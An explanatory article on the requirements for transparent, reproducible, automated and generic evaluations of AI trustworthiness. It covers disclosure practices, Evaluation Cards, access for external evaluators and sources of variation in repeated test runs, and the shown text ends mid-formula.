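# What it takes for an evaluation of AI trustworthiness to be transparent, reproducible, automated and generic

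## What are the four requirements and why are they asked of an evaluation?

To evaluate the trustworthiness of an AI system is to gather and judge evidence about whether people have good reason to rely on it for a stated use. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify this reliance, including robustness, fairness, privacy and accountability. The use matters because some errors that are acceptable in a program that recommends films would be unacceptable in one that ranks job applicants.

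*Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines evaluation as using a clear, documented method to determine whether, and how far, something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one such method. It follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, such as counting how many questions from a fixed dataset a system answers correctly. An evaluation can also draw on softer evidence, such as interviews with users.

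Several groups rely on the results of an evaluation. Developers want to know whether a system is ready and what to fix. Buyers use evaluations to choose between vendors and to check that a product suits their needs, and regulators use them to decide whether a system conforms to a rule or standard. The people a system affects, such as applicants whose CVs it sorts, also rely on the results but usually have no say in the evaluation. A good evaluation has to be useful to both developers and end users, who know different things. As NIST points out, a developer understands the model but may have little idea how resellers and customers will use it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the technical insight.

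### Seven requirements for the system

A widely used list of the properties in question comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The European Commission had set up the group, an independent panel, the year before. Its members wrote that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and they named seven requirements:

- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions and can properly oversee the system.
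- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the organisation protects personal data and controls the quality of data and access to it.
- **Transparency:** people can trace and understand the system's decisions, and they know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
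- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone, including people with disabilities.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** the system benefits people, future generations included, and is sustainable.
- **Accountability:** someone answers for the system and its outcomes, auditors can examine it, and people it harms can obtain redress.

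In July 2020 the group turned these requirements into a self-assessment questionnaire, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, after a pilot that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The organisation that builds or uses the system fills it in, ideally with a team that includes data scientists, lawyers, procurement officers and the staff who will work with the system. The team has to state, for instance, whether the system has a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely, whether the organisation consulted affected communities about the right definition of fairness, and whether independent third parties can audit the system.

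Most of the questions concern what the organisation did or considered. A team that can truthfully answer yes to nearly all of them has shown that it took care, but it may not have measured anything about how the system behaves. Where ALTAI calls for measurement, as with fairness, the organisation picks both the definition and the metric, so two firms could complete the list honestly for the same product and measure different things. The High-Level Expert Group on AI acknowledges these limits and does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list complies with the seven requirements. An outsider would need more than the completed list to check the answers or compare two products.

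### Four demands on the evaluation

Ten software testing researchers at the Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo took up that problem. Their argument starts from the observation that an AI system is still mostly software. In *Opening the Software Engineering Toolbox for the Assessment of Trustworthy AI*, Ahuja, Belaid and colleagues (2020) wrote that a definition of trustworthiness sets a goal, and that someone must then evaluate whether a given system reaches it. They asked that this evaluation be transparent and accessible, robust and reproducible, and as automated and generic as possible.

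Transparency and reproducibility also appear among the expert group's seven requirements, which can cause confusion because there they apply to the AI system rather than to its evaluation. An evaluator can publish every detail of how they tested a system whose inner workings nobody understands, and a vendor can test a simple, fully documented program in secret.

Ahuja and colleagues want transparency so that people can understand the results. A buyer who learns only that a product "passed" cannot tell what the evaluator tried, what counted as a pass, or whether the test resembled the buyer's own use. Accessibility means that people without technical training can understand the results too.

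They argue for assessments that people can repeat and compare, but explain less fully why reproducibility matters. Suppose a vendor reports a score of 92, and a buyer runs the same test on the same product and gets 81. The buyer cannot tell whether the product has changed, the vendor chose flattering settings, or the test is noisy. Until someone finds out, comparing the product with a rival that scored 86 means very little.

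Automation matters because one evaluation is seldom enough. The expert group wanted organisations to evaluate the seven requirements continuously throughout a system's life. NIST also treats results as valid only for a time, because an AI system's surroundings change and some systems keep learning after release. If each evaluation takes a month of expert labour, few organisations will repeat it after every update.

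Cost is also a reason to ask for a generic evaluation, one that works with little or no change on systems it was not designed for. Ahuja and colleagues speak of a low barrier for application to new AI systems. A small company or a local authority may be able to run an existing test even if it could not afford to design one, and a common test lets people compare products. However, there is also strong pressure to tailor evaluations. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a method for building assessments customised to each organisation's needs.

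Ahuja and colleagues argued that trustworthiness has no single criterion or metric, so a single technique for assessing it would be insufficient and perhaps not even possible. An assessment has to combine several techniques, each appropriate to some of the seven requirements and mature enough to rely on.

Their review of the requirements supports this. For privacy, they point to ARX, a tool that estimates the risk that someone could re-identify individuals in a dataset. It can also make the data less precise until every person's row is identical to at least *k* − 1 others, which is called *k*-anonymity. For fairness, they propose checking whether the training data contain every pairing of relevant attributes, such as each age group with each ethnic group. The idea comes from software testing, where small sets of tests that cover all pairs of features have found over 95% of faults in a wide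 range of programs. For robustness, they favour differential and metamorphic testing, which don't need an exact right answer for every input. Societal well-being, however, calls for randomised trials, observational studies or focus groups, and researchers can collect that evidence only after people have been using the system.

A re-identification risk, a list of missing attribute pairs and the findings of a focus group have no common unit, and there is no obvious way to combine them into a verdict, although Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a score or badge could summarise the results. The techniques also differ in how much they can establish. The pairing check can confirm that a dataset is diverse, but a diverse dataset of biased past decisions may still produce a biased system.

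The paper ends with several open questions. Are existing software engineering tools good enough to assess AI systems, or do evaluators need dedicated ones? How can people agree on acceptance criteria for trustworthiness? How many of the requirements can evaluators assess mostly automatically? What makes assessment hard for non-specialists and external users, and how should evaluators present results so that others can understand them?

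The most important question is whether an evaluation can be automated, because the other demands depend on the answer. If assessing a trustworthiness requirement takes a new focus group every time, the assessment is expensive to repeat and hard to apply to other systems. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) partly answer the question in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, which draws on 183 publications. They found that evaluators can use established metrics and testing procedures for technical requirements such as robustness, while human-centred requirements often call for more nuanced assessment of ethical, legal and cultural factors. Even for automated benchmarks, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) described consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge".

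### The basic measurement terms

Judging whether an evaluation meets the four requirements takes some vocabulary, most of it from psychology and metrology, the science of measurement. One example can illustrate all the terms. An employer wants to know whether a system that ranks CVs treats men and women fairly.

| Term | Meaning | In the CV example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The property the evaluator wants to measure | Fairness between men and women in hiring |
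| Construct validity | The degree to which a test measures the construct it claims to measure | High if the score tracks how the system treats women; low if it mostly tracks how well the system copes with unusual page layouts |
| External validity | The degree to which a result under test conditions holds in real use | A result from invented CVs also holds for the CVs that applicants send in |
| Protocol | The full set of decisions about how to run an evaluation: items, prompts, settings, number of runs and scoring | Which CVs to use, how often to submit each one, and how large a gap in rank counts as unfair |
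| Harness | The software that sends test items to a system, records what it does and computes scores | A script that submits the CVs overnight and tabulates the rankings |
| Repeatability | Agreement between results when the same evaluator runs the same protocol on the same system again | The employer runs the script on Monday and again on Tuesday and finds the same gap |
| Reproducibility | Agreement between results when a different evaluator, using the published protocol, evaluates the same system | A university laboratory follows the employer's written protocol and finds the same gap |

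*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from a construct, which has to be measured through indicators. Accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. The paper also lists trustworthiness as a construct, so an evaluator has to define what trustworthiness consists of and then choose indicators for it. Each of those choices is open to dispute.

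"Harness" has a second meaning in work on AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take actions in a loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the evaluation harness, which runs the tests, from the agent harness or scaffold, which enables a model to act as an agent. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and its scaffold together.

The meaning of "reproducibility" is even less settled. In 2020 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match usage in other sciences. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a team reproduces a result when it obtains it with the original authors' materials, and replicates it when it uses independently developed materials. The international vocabulary of metrology, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines reproducibility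 more broadly, under conditions that include different measuring systems, operators and places. To interpret "reproducible" in an evaluation report, a reader therefore needs to know what the second team kept the same.

### A repeatable test can measure the wrong thing

Suppose the employer's evaluator writes 500 pairs of CVs, identical except that one of each pair carries a man's name and the other a woman's. The harness submits them all, and the average gap in rank is zero. The result is the same the next day, and the same when the university laboratory runs the test. Yet the system may be ranking anyone with a two-year break in employment lower, which in practice would hurt mothers most. None of the invented CVs contains such a break, so repeating the test will not reveal the problem.

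Ahuja and colleagues recount a real case from medicine, the history of the spirometer, a device that measures how much air a person can exhale. For over a century, the predicted values for Black people were lower than those for white people, in part because the reference data came from Black men who worked in cotton fields, where lint had severely damaged their lungs. Even if the device gave the same reading every time, the comparison with "normal" would still be wrong. Because of this comparison, Black patients received very little help from medical insurers.

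*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, argues that reliability is necessary but insufficient, since a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) can reproduce the same score while consistently missing part of what it is meant to measure. Safety properties are especially prone to this problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which researchers first translate an abstract property into scenarios or prompts and then reduce the system's responses to numbers. Either step can lose part of the property. In the CV example, the first step turned fairness into a test that swaps names, and the second reduced the results to an average, which could hide a penalty for women in engineering jobs behind a bonus in nursing jobs.

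*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, offers some evidence of how common this problem is. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank a group of models in roughly the same order. Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed more, on average, than safety benchmarks did. Among benchmarks labelled refusal, safety detection or bias, the correlation between rankings was often near zero or negative, so a model's place in one ranking could be almost useless for predicting its place in another. The researchers do not take this as proof that the benchmarks are poorly constructed, because a concept such as bias may contain several distinct things. That caution is fair, but a buyer who sees one "bias" score may still wrongly assume that it covers them all.

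The four demands do not remove this risk. Ahuja and colleagues want each technique to suit the requirement it serves, which comes close to asking for validity. Transparency also helps, since a critic who can read the 500 pairs of CVs may notice that nobody in them ever took a career break. But automation can increase the risk. Evaluators from ten governments and the bodies they work with warn in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a decision to automate creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score, at the expense of the construct of interest.

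A test that fits its construct loosely can still be useful, because evidence too thin for a broad claim may support a narrower one, as Salaudeen and colleagues argue. For example, success at olympiad mathematics is weak evidence of human-level reasoning but reasonable evidence of competence at textbook linear algebra. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, similarly finds that validity is tractable one level below "safety", where a single dataset might measure a single tendency such as declining harmful requests. By the same reasoning, the employer could report that changing the names on these CVs made no difference to the average rank, but it would need further tests, starting with career breaks, before claiming anything about fairness in general.

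## What must be disclosed before others can understand and check a result?

Suppose the employer from the CV example reports only that changing the names made no difference to the average rank. An applicant may want to know what this means for her own chances. A university laboratory may want to run the test itself, and a regulator may want to see the rankings that the system produced. All three would call this "transparency", but they need different information, and an evaluator can satisfy one of them while telling the others almost nothing.

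*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an evaluation tool for people who don't program, argues that transparency always depends on the audience. Its example is log-probabilities, which show how likely a language model rated each piece of text it produced. A machine learning engineer can use them to find passages where the model was uncertain, but they are useless to a compliance officer who has to certify that the model does not invent medical claims.

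| Aim | What the evaluator must disclose | In the CV example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the result | Purpose, construct, scoring rule in plain language, a point of comparison, known limits, who ran the test and who paid | The test covers names but not career breaks, and the employer paid for it |
| Re-run the test | Test items, exact prompts, settings, number of runs, scoring code, harness and model version | The 500 pairs of CVs, the script and the release number of the ranking system |
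| Inspect the evidence | Logs of inputs and outputs, discarded runs, changes to the protocol, who had access to what and on which terms | Every ranking from every night, including any the employer left out |

Readers first need to know the purpose of an evaluation to interpret its result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a test, to define the construct precisely and to state what the definition leaves out. In its hiring example, one firm may care most about recall (not missing strong candidates) and another about precision (filtering out weak ones), so the same system could suit one firm and fail the other. Readers also need a point of comparison, since a score of 10% may be strong or poor depending on how people do on the same items.

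An expert who wants to re-run the test needs far more detail, including settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and the limit on output length, which can cut off an answer before the model reaches its conclusion. If a language model scored the answers, the expert also needs that model's version, instructions and settings. Evaluators often adjust prompts or scoring rules after seeing early outputs, so the network asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Without this record, others can't tell whether the evaluator fixed a fault or kept making changes until the score looked good.

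Logs can provide evidence that a second run cannot. If the employer ran its script on five nights and reported only the best result, the laboratory might never discover this by repeating the test, but complete logs would show it. Logs also remain useful after a vendor withdraws the version that the employer tested. However, evaluators cannot always publish their logs, which may contain personal data or trade secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have their own secrets to protect, such as unpublished test items.

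Many of the companies that build the best-known models fall well short of this. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored developers on 100 indicators, including whether outsiders could reproduce their trustworthiness evaluations. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and found that the companies evaluated their flagship models extensively but often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers could not judge how much contamination had inflated the scores.

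The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The new indicators and newly added companies may explain some of this drop. The totals also cover topics such as energy use and data labour, so they are only a rough guide to how openly a company evaluates its models. Still, IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, which suggests a commercial developer can disclose a great deal if it chooses to.

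### Forms that evaluators fill in by hand

Datasheets for datasets and model cards for models have become common. A model card includes test scores, but it has no structured place to explain how the evaluator obtained them. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) therefore provides a form for documenting the evaluation itself. The form's 27 questions, some mandatory, cover who made the evaluation and when, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and what reasons there are to think it reliable and valid.

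The researchers, all at Meta, filled in the form for three well-known benchmarks, including details that a buyer probably wouldn't learn from a leaderboard. The factsheet for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, states that the benchmark has only 164 problems, that the formatting of the prompt can shift performance by 10%, and that the test cases are public, so a model may have seen them in training. According to the factsheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the language model acting as judge agreed with human preferences 80% of the time, and the benchmark is unsuitable for assessing safety.

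A disclosure form is useful only if its answers are accurate. The MT-Bench factsheet gives the benchmark's size as 80 questions but describes its design as a continuous arena with periodic updates, which seems to fit a related project, Chatbot Arena, much better. The form's own designers appear to have made this mistake, so busy evaluators are likely to make similar ones.

The larger problem is that few people fill in such forms. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons. Checklists take a lot of mental effort and repeat work that teams have already done for model and system cards. The answers end up in separate documents that are hard to compare. Evaluators also have a weak incentive to fill them in, since most of the benefit goes to readers.

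### How Evaluation Cards work

Reuel and colleagues of the EvalEval Coalition, a research network, tried to avoid the problem by having software collect what people have already published. To decide what the software should look for, they screened 748 papers, kept 52, and extracted 730 recommendations about good evaluation practice from those. Two reviewers classified each recommendation independently and agreed closely. The team also interviewed 12 people who run evaluations or use the results.

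The recommendations span five stages: designing an evaluation, preparing it, running it, maintaining it and publishing the results. The cards include only items likely to leave a public trace. They omit pilot runs and most decisions that evaluators make before the test, although these can matter a great deal.

A claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is ambiguous because MATH is the name of a whole family of mathematics tests. Each score on a card therefore has a path with up to five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. For this score, the family is MATH, the composite is an index by the company Artificial Analysis, the benchmark is MATH-500, the split is the advanced mathematics questions and the metric is accuracy. If someone else reports a different "MATH" score for GPT-5, a reader can check whether they used the same questions.

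The software draws on model catalogues, Every Eval Ever (a community repository of evaluation runs) and Auto-BenchmarkCards. Auto-BenchmarkCards uses a language model to write descriptions of benchmarks from papers and online repositories, then checks the facts in them. It does not check whether a description leaves out something important.

The software must also recognise that "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" refer to the same model. When the team checked 200 model names and 200 benchmark names by hand, the software had matched 98.3% of the models correctly but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. It can report a false disagreement if it merges two different benchmarks, or miss a real one if it treats one benchmark as two.

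From this material the software computes four signals.

| Signal | What a reader can learn | How the software computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the basic settings for a re-run are available | It flags a result if the temperature or output limit is missing; for agents it also requires the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run |
| Completeness | How much documentation the benchmark has | It averages 28 fields, each scored from 0 to 1 |
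| Provenance | Who reported the score, and which risks the benchmark carries | It labels the report as coming from the developer, a third party or both together, and adds risk tags |
| Comparability | Whether different reports agree | It flags a gap of more than 5% of the metric's range |

The reproducibility signal appears if even one setting is missing. Completeness allows partial credit and is calculated for a benchmark *b* as C(*b*) = (1/28) Σ s(*f*, *b*), where s(*f*, *b*) is the share of field *f* that has content. A field with four parts, two of them empty, contributes 0.5 to the sum. All fields carry equal weight, so the type of score counts as much as an account of the benchmark's limitations. The comparability signal appears when (highest score − lowest score) / (maximum possible − minimum possible) exceeds 0.05, either between different set-ups or between different reporting parties.

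Readers can view the same record in two modes. Research mode lists each missing setting and shows how the set-ups behind two scores differ. Summary mode, the default, is for regulators and other non-technical readers. It replaces the list of missing settings with a sentence: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also explains what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. The people interviewed mostly liked the cards, but the team recruited them through its own contacts and has yet to run a systematic usability study. It is not yet known whether summary mode helps officials make better decisions.

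### What the cards reveal about public reporting

By June 2026 the cards covered 101,955 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues grouped these into 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark path and metric. Of these, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of the settings that the reproducibility signal requires. The signal does not cover random seeds or hardware, so even a result that passes may be impossible to reproduce. For benchmarks that test agents, no result came with an evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

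Developers documented their tests even less than third parties did. In 180 cases, a developer and a third party had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The third parties disclosed 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers disclosed none.

An evaluator may have disclosed a setting that the data lists as missing. Some of the data comes from leaderboards, so the software could miss a temperature that a developer gave in a technical report.

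The same caution applies even more to completeness. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, equivalent to three full fields out of 28, and Reuel and colleagues conclude that documentation is thin. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an automatically written description. In the team's profile of GPT-5, benchmarks with such a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. The median therefore seems to reflect mainly how many benchmarks the software has yet to describe, and is weak evidence of how well creators document their benchmarks.

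Of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party, so readers had no second score to compare. In the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, scores differed by more than 5% in 94 (51.9%). For instance, three organisations reported GPT-5 scores on MATH-500 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Such gaps can come from different prompts or settings, among other causes.

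Some of the gaps may also arise because the scores are for different models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. But Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may have tested different ones. The 181 groups are also a tiny part of the published record and may not be typical of it, so they don't show that half of all published scores are unreliable.

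The 5% threshold is also crude because it ignores sampling error. If two organisations each put 100 questions to a model that has an even chance of getting each one right, their scores will differ by more than five percentage points over 40% of the time through luck alone. With 10,000 questions each, a gap of four points would almost certainly be real, yet the software would not flag it.

An evaluation could get a perfect completeness score without being rigorous. The employer could document every detail of its CV test even if the test included no CVs with career breaks. Reuel and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents thorough documentation as proof of a good evaluation. They therefore award no grades or pass marks, though they admit that completeness scores could still be misread as measures of quality.

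### Access for outside evaluators

Public documents are of limited use when much of the evidence is confidential and takes expertise to interpret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore argues for independent auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information, who would check developers' safety claims on everyone else's behalf. It finds that even the best third-party assessments of AI use far less non-public information than audits in more established industries.

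Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Companies also grant this access voluntarily. Evaluators therefore have to "stay on their good side", according to a source in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). This is awkward for evaluators who may have to publish unfavorable results.

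In September 2026, several leading AI companies called for embedding outside evaluators, or letting them work inside the company. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third parties amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026).

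The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees and to be able to talk privately with staff. Companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. They should not retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion, for example by suing.

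The letter demands that evaluators keep full editorial control over what they publish and be open about their methods, findings and terms of access. A company could ask for redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. Those categories are broad, so it matters a good deal who decides what falls under them. Several signatories run evaluation organisations and could gain work from such arrangements, although the conditions would bind them too.

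Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access to a finished model is not enough. A model can cause harm while a company is using it internally, long before release. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model and how it responds to warning signs. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in the argument. But the argument is sound, because testing a finished model cannot show whether anyone at the company reads the monitoring alerts.

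But access only gives an evaluator the chance to gather evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results are useful now that key companies have committed to opening their operations. If an evaluator spent three months inside a company, saw everything, and reported only that there were no serious concerns, readers would be relying on the evaluator's word instead of the company's. That may be an improvement, but they would still have nothing to check.

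The evaluator could tell others much more without publishing any confidential files. For example, a regulator who reads the CV system's logs at the vendor's office could report how many rankings she examined, how she chose them, which files the vendor withheld, and how often women with career breaks ranked lower than similar women without breaks.

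## When does repeating an evaluation give the same answer?

Suppose the employer publishes its 500 pairs of CVs, its script and all its settings, and the university laboratory runs the same test. The laboratory will probably get a slightly different result, as would the employer if it repeated the test, because most modern AI systems and some of the programs that score them do not give the same output every time. A small difference is harmless if it would not change anyone's decision. A large one needs an explanation, so an evaluator has to know what can make results vary.

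### Variation in the system's answers

The most familiar source of variation is sampling. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A higher temperature setting gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being picked. A different pick early in an answer can change the rest of it.

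Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect with 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. They had 16 models attempt each problem five times with each of two prompts, at a low temperature of 0.3, and used LeetCode's own tests to check whether each program worked. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so the variation between runs came from the remaining 20%.

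Some scoring systems magnify this variation. An Elo rating, which comes from chess, estimates a player's strength from results against rated opponents. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran five models on the same eight programming contests three times and computed their ratings. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 points on the first run and 1,503 on the second. In one very hard contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem on one run and none on another, and its ratings for that contest differed by 1,348 points.

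An evaluator can set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. This removes the deliberate randomness, but the answers may still vary. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so rounding can make (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c). The graphics processors that run language models often process several users' prompts in a single batch, and the order of the additions can depend on what else is in the batch. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks.

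In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions alongside changing batches of other questions, on four models small enough to fit on one processor. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted appreciably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The shifts were similar in size for all four models. Long answers probably vary more than short ones, because they contain more places where two tokens have similar probabilities. Storing the model's numbers at higher precision reduces these shifts but can double the memory the model needs.

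Most evaluators access the best-known models through a company's servers, and the company controls some of the conditions. Zhou and colleagues wanted to use the same settings for all 16 models but could not, because Anthropic's service did not accept both of their sampling settings together and OpenAI's o4-mini accepted neither. Another laboratory that accesses a model through a different provider may face different restrictions.

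Limits on length and time can matter even more. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) sent one prompt to 11 models, first with a limit of 1,500 tokens and then with 8,000. Eight models failed under the lower limit but gave a valid answer under the higher one. An evaluator who had used only the lower limit might have concluded that these models could not do the task.

An evaluator also has to trust the provider about which model answered. Sarkar requested models by name and could not verify that the provider had served those models. If a provider quietly changed a model but kept its name, the change would look just like random variation.

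The wording of the prompt is easier to control. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents and used another model to paraphrase each instruction in five ways. Most agents handled simulated technical faults well, such as a tool timing out, but some did noticeably worse when only the phrasing changed. An evaluator can remove this variation by always using the same wording, but the score then holds only for that wording, and a laboratory that writes its own prompt may get a different score.

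Agents' results vary more between runs than those of systems that answer a single question, because each action affects what the agent can do next. *SWE-bench Verified* is a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports on 60,000 attempts at its tasks, with three models and two scaffolds. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used, and its standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. A developer who reports an improvement of two or three points from one run may have measured only noise.

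Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make mistakes. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, found the most variation between runs on complex tasks that involved several applications and the least on simple operations in a single application. In one comparison, a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model looked equally good by their best score, 0.80, but the Qwen model could not reproduce its best run.

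### Variation in the scoring

An agent that does exactly the same thing twice might not get the same score. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (July 2026), for example, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues audited four families of benchmarks for tool calling, an agent's use of outside software such as databases and calendars. They ran one of these, LiveMCPBench, 23 times with the same agent, the same 95 tasks and the same settings.

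The scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. Two vendors selling the same agent could each run the same benchmark once and accurately report scores almost 19 points apart.

LiveMCPBench uses a language model to score agents in two steps. The model first lists the key points that a successful attempt at the task should cover, then judges the agent's work against that list. The harness repeats both steps on every run, so the list may be stricter in one run than in another, and the judge may reach a different verdict on a borderline case even if the list is the same. The default judge was also a smaller model than the one LiveMCPBench recommended.

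The 5.4 points reflect variation in the agent's own behaviour as well as the judge's inconsistency. To separate the two, Vaghasiya and colleagues would have had to record one set of attempts and have the judge score it repeatedly.

A rough calculation suggests that something may also have affected whole runs. If every task had a 69.4% chance of success, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points. In practice, an agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others, so the figure for independent tasks should be even lower, yet the observed figure is 5.4 points. Perhaps a tool was unavailable during some runs, which would have lowered the results on many tasks at once. But 23 runs are too few to be sure.

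### Trying a study again ten weeks later

The last source of variation is time. In September 2026, Sarkar published an audit of their own evaluation, which had ranked eight models by how consistently they identified the rules and conditions in a prompt. Each model had received the same prompts several times, and its score measured how closely its answers agreed.

The measurements ended on 11 June. When Sarkar tried the eight models again on 17 August, the provider had withdrawn four of them, so nobody, including Sarkar, can now run the study as it was. Of the 15 models the study mentioned anywhere, ten were gone.

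Sometimes a provider redirects requests for an old model instead of rejecting them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of its main results because Google had retired the model and was routing requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers, who work at Google, knew about the change. An outsider who missed it could have published Gemini 3.6 Flash's score as Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

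Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, which made it possible to check the original analysis without running anything again. Several conclusions turned out to depend on choices that the study had not documented:

- **Duplicate measurements:** Sarkar had tested some prompts more than once, in separate rounds. The published table used the results from the round with the larger time budget. Using the earliest round instead, which is just as reasonable, changed the figures for four of the eight models. It also cut the share of cases with perfect agreement from 27.6% to 20.5%.
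- **A tolerance:** The study asked how many runs it took for a result to settle down. The documentation defined "settled" relative to the long-run average, but the code used a fixed amount. Under the first definition 80 of 98 cases settled before the final run, and under the second only 50 did.
- **A time limit:** An earlier version had described models from DeepSeek and Zhipu as inaccessible. The likeliest cause was that Sarkar's own software gave up after 60 seconds, which is too short for some models that reason at length. Sarkar withdrew the claim.

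Another researcher could have made these choices differently and published a different table from the same model outputs.

The ranking was also uncertain, especially at the top. Sarkar drew new samples from the prompts 10,000 times and ranked the models again each time. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but each of the top two kept its place in only 68%, so Sarkar could not tell which model was most consistent. The original table showed none of these problems. The study was small and its task unusual, so it can't show how often other evaluations have the same problems.

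### Tests across laboratories

The discussion so far covers evaluators repeating their own tests. The direct way to measure reproducibility is to have several laboratories test the same system and compare how much the results vary between laboratories with how much they vary within each one.

National institutes have taken some steps in this direction. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three published joint testing exercises by the body now known as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The first was a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity, and the third, in July 2025, covered agents. The paper reports finding no later one.

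*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the third exercise. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led the work on cybersecurity. Other participants included Japan, Kenya, France and the European Commission. The participants focused mainly on the problems that arise in testing agents, and treated the scores as secondary. The main metrics for fraud and leaks were how often the agents passed and how often language models disagreed with human annotators about an agent's behaviour. Neither metric measures how closely two institutes would agree if each tested the same agent independently.

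### What repetition can and cannot reduce

An evaluator can reduce some of the variation by averaging over several runs. Suppose a system attempts n items in each of K runs. The uncertainty in its mean score has three parts:

Variance of the mean score = B/n + R/K + W/(nK)

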